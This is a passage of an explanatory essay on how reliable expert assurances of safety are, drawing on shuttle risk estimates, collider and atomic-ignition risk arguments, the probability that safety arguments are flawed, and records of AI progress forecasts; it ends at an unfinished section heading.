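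NASA flew 135 shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, a rate of about 1 in 68 missions. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, as managers claimed, the probability of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%. Two accidents are enough to discredit the managers' figure, though they are too few to tell 1 in 50 from 1 in 150, and the risk changed as NASA altered the design. *Columbia* broke up in 2003 because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing. Managers had become used to foam hitting shuttles on earlier flights.

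Feynman thought much better of the people who checked the shuttle's software. A separate group tested each new version as a hostile customer would, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. He saw none of the gradual lowering of standards that he had found with the boosters and engines. These people worked on the same spacecraft as the people who accepted eroded seals, so judging an assurance from NASA required knowing how the checking was done, as well as its source.

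### Measuring overconfidence

All three cases are famous because of what happened afterwards. Scientific measurements allow a fairer test, because scientists state how large their errors may be and others often measure the same quantity again.

In *Not Normal* (2017), the physicist David Bailey analysed about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. The data came from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and exercises in which many laboratories measure the same thing, in fields from chemistry to toxicology. He divided the difference between pairs of measurements of the same quantity by their combined stated uncertainty. If one laboratory reports 10.0 ± 0.3 and another reports 12.5 ± 0.4, their combined uncertainty is 0.5, so the difference of 2.5 is five times the uncertainty.

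If scientists judged their uncertainties correctly and errors followed the usual bell curve, a gap that large would turn up about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found that such gaps were up to about 100,000 times more common, which at the upper end means a few in every hundred comparisons. Medical researchers were generally about as good as physicists at judging their uncertainties.

The large disagreements probably come from mistakes and problems that scientists don't know about, which their stated uncertainty therefore doesn't cover. This matters most when somebody quotes a very small probability. A scientist can be roughly right about how much her results usually vary and still be wrong by a factor of thousands about how often they will be far off. But Bailey studied measurements of existing things, so his results don't show how often people are wrong about what a new technology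 will do. People might do worse at those predictions, since they get less practice and less correction.

Overconfident forecasts also occur outside laboratories. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, describe financial models that assume share prices follow a bell curve. On that assumption, a crash like the one in October 1987 should happen once in several billion lifetimes of the universe. They also cite a survey in which more than 80% of entrepreneurs gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, although the survival rate for new businesses can be as low as 33%.

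Forecasters are well calibrated if things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. A weather forecaster can check this after a few hundred days. Goodwin and Wright point out that someone who forecasts rare disasters mostly can't, because the disasters hardly ever happen. Some tiny probabilities are still reliable because they can be calculated. Goodwin and Wright note that a given set of numbers in the British lottery had a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning, which anyone could work out from the rules of the draw. NASA's managers had no such rules, and they had far too few flights to support their figure of 1 in 100,000 by counting failures.

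### When the warnings were wrong

People who warn of disaster make mistakes too. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the Earth as a storehouse stuffed with explosives, possibly waiting only for a suitable detonator. In 1939 the *New York Times* science writer William Laurence claimed that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole in the ground 100 miles across. No bomb has made a crater close to that size.

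In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules along these lines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years.

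The feared epidemics never came. Precautions probably don't fully explain this, because thousands of laboratories have since done recombinant DNA experiments under much looser rules, and companies grow altered bacteria in huge tanks to make insulin. If ordinary work of this kind were as dangerous as some people feared, we would probably have seen the harm by now. This experience is less reassuring about someone who sets out to make a germ more dangerous.

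It would still be unfair to say that Berg and his colleagues predicted a disaster, because they said that they could not exclude one and asked for time to find out. This caused some delay and a lot of paperwork. Later experience showed that the danger was smaller than many of them had feared, but not that they could have known this in 1974.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, and accepted only four as false alarms. One was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, in which the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never arrived, and some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disorder. The other three concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. They concluded that many of the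 remaining cases were real risks, were still unresolved, or involved supposed dangers that governments had never regulated.

The figure of four in 88 is the share of disputed warnings that two researchers agreed were false under their own definition, not the share of all warnings that turn out to be false. They counted only alarms that led to regulation, which left out any scare that frightened millions of people but changed no law. The undecided cases are a bigger problem, because it is very hard to show that a chemical never harms anyone, so a baseless alarm can stay in that group for decades. Counting every alarm still unconfirmed after 20 years as false might give a much higher number, but it would wrongly include warnings about harms that take longer than that to appear.

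### Why famous failures give no error rate

Notorious cases in which experts wrongly said that something was safe or impossible don't show how often such assurances fail, because nobody has counted the ones that held. Ten failures would be half of all assurances if experts had given 20, but only one in a thousand if they had given 10,000.

It isn't clear which expert assurances to count. An engineer who certifies a lift gives an assurance, and nearly all of those hold. People remember Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" because of Hiroshima. If no element had been able to sustain a chain reaction, his remark would have been a sensible comment on proton beams, known only to historians of physics.

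Some assurances from the same years proved correct. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston considered whether an experiment that turned hydrogen into helium might detonate all the water on Earth, and thought the probability too remote to take seriously. At a meeting of American physicists in April 1939, the participants disagreed about whether a bomb was practical, but they seem to have agreed that nobody was going to blow up the world. These statements are rarely quoted, but a count of expert assurances should include them as well as Rutherford's.

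Selection effects can also hide failed assurances. If experts had said an experiment could not cause human extinction and it then did, nobody would be left to record the error. A clean record for assurances about extinction is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than a clean record for assurances about lifts, because people survive to report lift accidents.

Even with a complete count of past assurances, one would have to choose which cases to average, a problem Goodwin and Wright describe for forecasting in general. A broad group gives a more reliable average but includes many cases that have little in common with the one at hand, while a narrow group resembles it more closely but may contain almost no cases. Lifts, new drugs and power stations would dominate a list of all technical assurances, and the average would be reassuring. If one kept only assurances about technologies that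 nobody had yet built and that might kill millions of people, few cases would remain, and historians would disagree about how to classify several of them, including Rutherford's.

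## Has a catastrophe ever been ruled out by calculation?

Nobody knows how often expert assurances fail, so the best way to judge a particular one is to look at the argument behind it. Physicists have at least twice had to argue in detail that an experiment would not destroy the world, first when building the atomic bomb and later before switching on large particle colliders. They were almost certainly right both times, but some of their arguments contained mistakes that went unnoticed for years.

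### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer brought a small group of theorists to Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, one of them, Edward Teller, reportedly calculated that the explosion might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. He took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, and they decided that the bomb would not do this. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

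The first nuclear test, Trinity, took place in July 1945. A year later Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case against atmospheric ignition in a report for the Los Alamos laboratory, and the wartime reasoning was probably similar.

Air is mostly nitrogen. When nitrogen nuclei collide fast enough, some fuse and release energy, which heats the surrounding air. The reaction spreads only if each newly heated patch of air gains energy faster than it loses it, so the three physicists compared the two rates. Most of the loss occurs through electrons, which take energy from the fast nuclei and give it off as radiation when they swerve past other nuclei. The radiation escapes because air is very transparent to it.

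Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched. In experiments with neutrons, nitrogen's effective target area had been at most about a sixteenth of what this assumption implied. Even with these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

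A safety factor of 1.6 seems small when everyone's life depends on it, and engineers commonly give lift cables a factor of about ten. But a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to heat enough air to that temperature, and the Trinity bomb was a ball about a metre and a half across. In such a large fireball, the escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off still more of their energy.

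The physicist Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller noted a "distant probability" that the fire might spread in some more complicated way, and that they wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Their calculation addressed one way in which a bomb might end the world, but they also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Teller had written to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the danger of a hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour.

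In March 1946 another physicist, Percy Bridgman, worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he objected that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what might happen so far into new territory, which is the problem of unawareness.

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated what a self-sustaining nuclear explosion in air or water would require. They found that the oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain. Even then, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested.

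### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to her, he had decided he would stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculations had put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

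Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The 1946 report gives no probability of catastrophe and no basis for deriving one. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that Compton did give the figure and considered a risk of about that size barely acceptable. That view is hard to reconcile with Compton's remark about the final curtain.

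Comparing energy gains with energy losses shows whether air can burn, provided the assumptions are right. Any remaining risk of ignition came almost entirely from the chance that they were wrong, which the comparison does not measure.

### Collisions that have already happened

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. That July the *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". The laboratory asked a group of physicists to investigate. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considered three possible disasters.

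1. The collider might make a black hole that swallows the Earth. Even on generous assumptions, gravity in the collisions fell short of what this requires by a factor of 10²² (1 followed by 22 zeros).
2. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might tip it into another. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Physicists call this vacuum decay.
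3. The collider might make a strangelet, a small lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks, that turns ordinary matter into more of the same. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last long enough, the collider would have to be able to make one, and it would have to have a negative charge. Experts thought each of these unlikely.

The physicists also used evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at comparable energies had already happened close enough for any vacuum decay to have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper limit of 2 in 10³⁶ on the chance that collisions of this kind at RHIC would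 trigger vacuum decay. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so the limit for gold was weaker, at 2 in 10²⁶.

They assessed the risk from strangelets by looking at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Over its lifetime, cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface without destroying it. But a strangelet made there would hit the lunar soil at high speed and might break up, whereas two beams that meet head-on could produce one that is almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and make them explode. Since astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years, the group put the risk from ten years of RHIC at less than 2 in 100 million.

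That argument has a loophole too, because a strangelet might last long enough to do damage on Earth but decay before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues replied that finding a loophole in a limit does not make a strangelet more likely, and that no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily bad physics.

### A comfortable margin

In the first version of their report, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that two of their limits, about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent pointed out that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 limit on the chance of destroying the Earth. With six billion people alive, that limit allows an average loss of up to 600,000 lives. Jaffe and colleagues withdrew the remark, tightened their limits tenfold and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, but they still thought the theoretical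 arguments were enough on their own. As Kent understands it, the US government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the first version.

These figures are upper limits, and both groups' analyses are consistent with a risk of zero. A limit of 1 in 10,000 means only that the cosmic-ray evidence could not rule out a risk that high.

In 2015 Kent suggested that these good physicists may have mistaken excellent evidence that a disaster at RHIC was unlikely for evidence that its chance was negligible. If a catastrophe had been nearly certain, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon would have had practically no chance of surviving. But if the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, one would expect only about one dangerous strangelet in the Moon's whole history. The Moon would then have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival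 is weak evidence against a risk of that size.

Dar and his colleagues made a similar mistake. They said their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as the limit allowed, the collider would probably destroy the Earth within that time.

Kent also compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which allowed a yearly risk of at most about one in a million of killing a handful of people. Applied to everyone alive, the same standard would require the yearly risk of destroying the Earth to be well below 1 in 10¹⁵. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Others involved in the decisions suggested that a risk from a collider might be acceptable if it was smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent answered that the existence of a larger, unavoidable danger is not normally treated as a reason to accept an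 avoidable one.

### The survivors' mistake

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out a different problem when RHIC had been running for five years. We could not have observed the destruction of our own world, so its survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare. Even if vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observer would live in a region that had escaped so far by chance. This removed the basis for the very low upper limits on the risk of vacuum decay.

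One remedy is to look at things whose destruction would not have killed us. The other planets and many very old stars still exist, which is evidence against natural black holes and strangelets that destroy planets. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because nobody could see it coming, so Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such catastrophes strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. They combined this with the Brookhaven report's estimate that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times more likely than accelerators to trigger one, which gave a limit of one in a trillion per year for accelerators. Over ten years, that is about 500 trillion times weaker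 than the earlier limit for gold.

The first version of this correction also contained an error. Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* showed that the argument from the Earth's age works only for disasters that would also have prevented the planet from forming. A black hole that passed through before the Sun existed would not have prevented that. Kent also noted that the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10 under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report. In a revised version, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age only for vacuum decay and thanked Kent, among others, for spotting loopholes.

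None of this showed that RHIC was dangerous. But outside critics took several years to find mistakes in an argument that some very good physicists had written for a government laboratory.

### Three arguments about black holes

People raised the same worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which started up in 2008. According to some theories with extra dimensions of space, it might make microscopic black holes. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gave three arguments that such black holes would be harmless, each designed to hold even if the previous ones failed.

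The first is that the black holes would vanish in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes evaporate, and physicists have since derived the same result in several ways. Quantum theory also implies that anything will decay unless a conservation law forbids it, and none forbids these black holes from decaying.

Suppose that this is wrong and the black holes are stable. Many would start out charged, because the LHC would make them by colliding particles that are mostly charged. Cosmic rays would also have made charged black holes, and electrical forces would have stopped them inside the Earth or, if they were heavier, inside the Sun. Yet the Earth and the Sun have survived for billions of years. This argument might not apply to black holes that lost their charge, but physicists know of no consistent theory in which they lose it without also evaporating.

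Giddings and Mangano then suppose that even this happens. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would usually fly straight through the Earth, while a slow one from the collider might stay inside it and grow, so the simple comparison with cosmic rays fails. How fast the black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity stops behaving normally because of the extra dimensions. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to grow dangerous. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have got stuck in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, and destroyed them, but astronomers can see such stars that are more than a billion years old. Every possible distance falls under at least one of these results, and distances between 1.5 and 20 nanometres under both.

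Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption worst for their case wherever they were unsure. They assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. The evidence from distant stars also avoids Tegmark and Bostrom's problem, because we would still be here if those stars had been destroyed. The physicist Rainer Plaga challenged the argument within two months, and *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008) replied to him.

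Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. It also quotes the particle physicist Lisa Randall, who said in another context that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if the uncertainty in its assumptions is much greater.

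### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this thought into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and that is all a safety report can give. The catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so its total probability is the sum of the two:

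P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. In a billion such cases, the argument would be sound in about 999 million, with about one catastrophe among them, and flawed in the other million, with about 1,000 catastrophes. The overall risk is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering that figure to one in a trillion would make almost no difference, because nearly all the risk comes from the cases where the argument is flawed. The same reasoning applies to a report that calls a catastrophe impossible, since the risk may still be above zero if the argument could be wrong.

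The chance that an argument is flawed is hard to estimate. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. One analysis suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat such rates as a minimum for serious flaws. A safety report that hundreds of hostile readers have checked may be less likely to be flawed than an ordinary medical paper.

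Longer arguments have more room for error. Dar and his colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their limit on strangelets. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%. *Probing the Improbable* concludes that this would far outweigh the group's limit of 2 in a billion per year. Whether it does depends on how likely a catastrophe is if the argument contains a mistake. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of 3 in a million, far above the limit. The added risk is below the limit only if that chance is less than about 1 in 1.5 million.

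Jaffe and colleagues could argue for the second kind of figure, since a flaw in their reasoning about the Moon is no reason to think that strangelets exist. Ord and colleagues reply that hardly anyone knows how likely disaster is if a safety argument is flawed, so assuming that the probability is tiny requires a substantive argument. In their LHC example, society accepts an average loss of up to 1,000 lives, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if it is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. Many physicists would say that it is far below that, but the safety report did not try to show it.

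### Theories, models and sums

Ord and colleagues divide the mistakes an argument can contain into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, the model that applies it to the case may leave out something important, or the calculation may be wrong. An argument is sound only if it avoids all three, so they write the probability that it is sound as P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C), where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C means that the calculation is correct.

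Calculation errors are common even when people have strong reasons to be careful. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital studies suggest that staff get about 1 or 2% of drug doses wrong. Kent's own article on collider risks misstated one of the Brookhaven limits by a factor of two, and he corrected it in 2015 after a reader queried it.

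Their main example of a model error is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954. The designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb released 15. Fallout reached some of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and had treated the lithium-7 as nearly inert. But fast neutrons in the explosion also split the lithium-7, which made more tritium. The mistake didn't involve any new law of physics, and the designers knew that mistakes could kill people. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller would have been less exposed to a mistake like this, because they assumed that their nuclei reacted as often as possible.

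Ord and colleagues give Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as an example of a theory error. Kelvin calculated from the way the Earth loses heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. Some geophysicists have since argued that his larger mistake was to treat the interior as a solid that only conducts heat, when hot rock also rises slowly through it. That would be a model error, so the three kinds of error are not always easy to separate.

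Independent checks help with all three. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. This is why Giddings and Mangano's case is stronger than any one of its parts. But arguments that look separate often share an assumption. Kent notes that the Brookhaven limits from the Moon and the stars rely partly on theory, so a mistake in the theory might undermine both. People who repeat a calculation may also find the result they expect. Biologists counted 48 human chromosomes for more than 30 years, although there are 46. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk and another argue that it is real, with the two teams repeatedly criticising each other's work.

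### Objections to the formula

One objection is that doubt about an argument might just as well lower the estimated risk as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that it can. If a report puts the chance of disaster at 99.9%, for example, the possibility of a mistake should make readers less sure of disaster. But when the reported chance is one in a billion, doubt nearly always raises the estimate, because almost any other figure is higher.

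Another objection is that anyone who followed the formula could never do anything, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way in which it would, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. This works for pencils, but it is less clear what to do about a mechanism that somebody has described in detail and that physicists consider almost absurd, such as a negatively charged strangelet. People then have to judge how plausible the mechanism is, and the formula includes no method for doing so.

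The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues accept this and suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value. The estimate is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still 100 times the report's figure. Their paper contains small mistakes. It calls the lost spacecraft the Mars Climate Observer, and it describes lithium-7, which is stable, as decaying. Neither affects the argument, and a paper with mistakes can still have a sound conclusion.

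### What the physicists had to work with

Calculation ruled out some catastrophes, or came as close as anyone could reasonably ask. The physicists who did the calculations had several advantages, and people who study AI have only some of them.

The physicists had identified the mechanisms they were assessing. They could say exactly what would have to happen for air to burn, and Weaver and Wood could say how far real conditions were from those required. People have identified mechanisms for an AI catastrophe too, but nobody has found a quantity, like the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, that would settle whether any of them can happen.

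Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also had theories that others had tested for decades, so they didn't need to build a bomb to calculate how much energy hot electrons radiate. Developers have no comparable theory for calculating a trained model's behavior from the numbers inside it.

Cosmic rays had already caused collisions similar to those in the collider experiments, many more times than people ever would. AGI has no comparable natural record. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limits on the risk of catastrophe do not generally apply to disasters that only become possible once people develop a certain technology.

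Independent arguments are the advantage AI researchers could most easily have. People have offered many reasons to think that AI will not cause a catastrophe, and the formula applies to each. But one reason can make up for the failure of another only if the two don't share a weak assumption.

The claimed probabilities are different too. Philosophers use the term "Pascal's mugging" for using a tiny probability of an enormous loss to justify almost any demand. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that worries about AI are not an example of this, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are "very far from tiny", though it accepts that they are rough and contested.

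Whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere also didn't depend on people's decisions, because nitrogen reacts the same way whoever sets off the bomb. The risk from AGI does depend on people's decisions, as Teller said the risk from the hydrogen bomb did.

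## How well has the behaviour of AI systems been predicted?

Developers cannot calculate what a trained model will do, so they have to forecast it from what earlier models did. Forecasters have now made enough dated predictions about AI to check, and their accuracy has depended on what they were predicting. Forecasts of how fast AI improves overall have tended to be the most accurate. Forecasts of when it will be able to do a particular thing have tended to be less accurate, and forecasts of how it will then behave the least.

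### Overall progress

In April 2025 a small forecasting group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. The scenario included figures for particular dates, and the group graded the first of them in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress would take about 18 months.

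The 65% is an average by category, which the authors preferred because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Individual results varied a lot. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion the authors had predicted. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can fix faults in real software. The authors had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%.

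The group's second grading, in August 2026, put the pace at 70 to 90% of the forecast. The group said its biggest error was about how prominent AI would become in the public's mind, since the survey it relied on showed no change. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was also well behind the forecast, partly because the AI Futures Project had since decided that its estimate of the speed-up when it wrote the scenario had been too high. It had also expected the Chinese government to bring the country's AI projects together by about the middle of 2026, but had seen no sign of this. That was a political decision, which could not have been predicted from trends in test scores.

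The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the most dramatic part of the scenario is not due until 2027. Still, a forecast that gets the direction right and the speed wrong by a third is useful, though an error of that size can disrupt some plans.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, also suggests that overall progress is partly predictable. The best score has risen fairly steadily since 2024, and the AI Futures Project put the current rate at 15 points a year. But this is a trend, not one of Popper's laws, and it has already changed once. The index rose more slowly before 2024, so anyone who extended the earlier line would have predicted too little progress. Even with a perfect forecast of the index, a developer would not know whether next year's model will have a specific ability, such as being able to break into a bank.

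### Particular abilities

At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the actual results on five tests.

| Test | Best score beforehand | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
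| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The mathematics forecast was less impressive than it looks in the table, because some respondents had an easier task. A new OpenAI model, o3, raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and several weeks after the survey opened, the organisers updated the figures they showed respondents. Those who saw the new figures only had to predict a rise from 24%.

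The respondents came mostly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated the combined revenue of three leading AI companies by nearly half, predicting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rating went from "medium" to "high", a change the respondents had given only a 30% chance. Events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often, so this one doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, but Epoch AI thinks the respondents underestimated how much a model could help a beginner.

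Forecasters who were more sceptical of AI progress did worse. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, about AI and other risks. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

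Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 40 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, so a single surprise proves little. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups also underestimated progress on three other tests, covering mathematics problems, exam questions and reading comprehension. The four errors may have a single cause, though, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would probably get all four wrong.

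The institute now surveys a standing panel, which is also divided. A quarter of the superforecasters expect AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming-competition problems. That is well above the panel's median forecast. The panel also forecasts the time horizon that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures for leading models. An 80% time horizon of one hour means that a model succeeds four times in five at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the longest 80% horizon at the time as 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, while the superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3.

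According to the AI Futures Project, the same figure would reach about three working weeks (120 hours) by then on a typical path at the speed of *AI 2027*. That is 35 times the median expert's forecast, which shows how widely forecasters can differ even about a year ahead. METR has trouble measuring such long horizons, so it may not be clear at the end of the year which forecast was more accurate.

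Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey of 421 people, tried a more concrete method. In January 2026 she chose five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. She scored them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, with considerable help from two AI models. Several AI systems had got perfect scores at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and one had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. But she found no clear case of an AI system organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and none was close to organising a wedding.

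Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities still look quite good. If they were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by December. By August it had certainly completed two and probably a third. She thought it had beaten a fourth "in spirit", because it had settled open questions in mathematics, though it might not be able to write the paper. She was less successful at predicting which tasks AI would complete first, since an AI that can solve the hardest Olympiad problem may not be able to order a cake, as a person with that ability usually could.

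### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some enthusiasts have expected AI to advance faster than it did. *2025 in AI predictions* checks Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and rates it mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none did. These problems are a handful of famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar reward. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, but it did not.

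Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved in both directions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* follows a question on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public. In 2020 the median forecast put AGI about 50 years away. By February 2026 the median was 2033, up from 2031 a year earlier. The question also requires some skill at robotics, so it partly measures how people expect robots to develop. The median moved by decades in six years, and nobody yet knows whether the 2020 or the 2026 forecast is closer to the truth. If the newer forecast is right, anyone who put off thinking about AGI because of the 2020 figure had much less time than they expected.

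### Do abilities appear suddenly?

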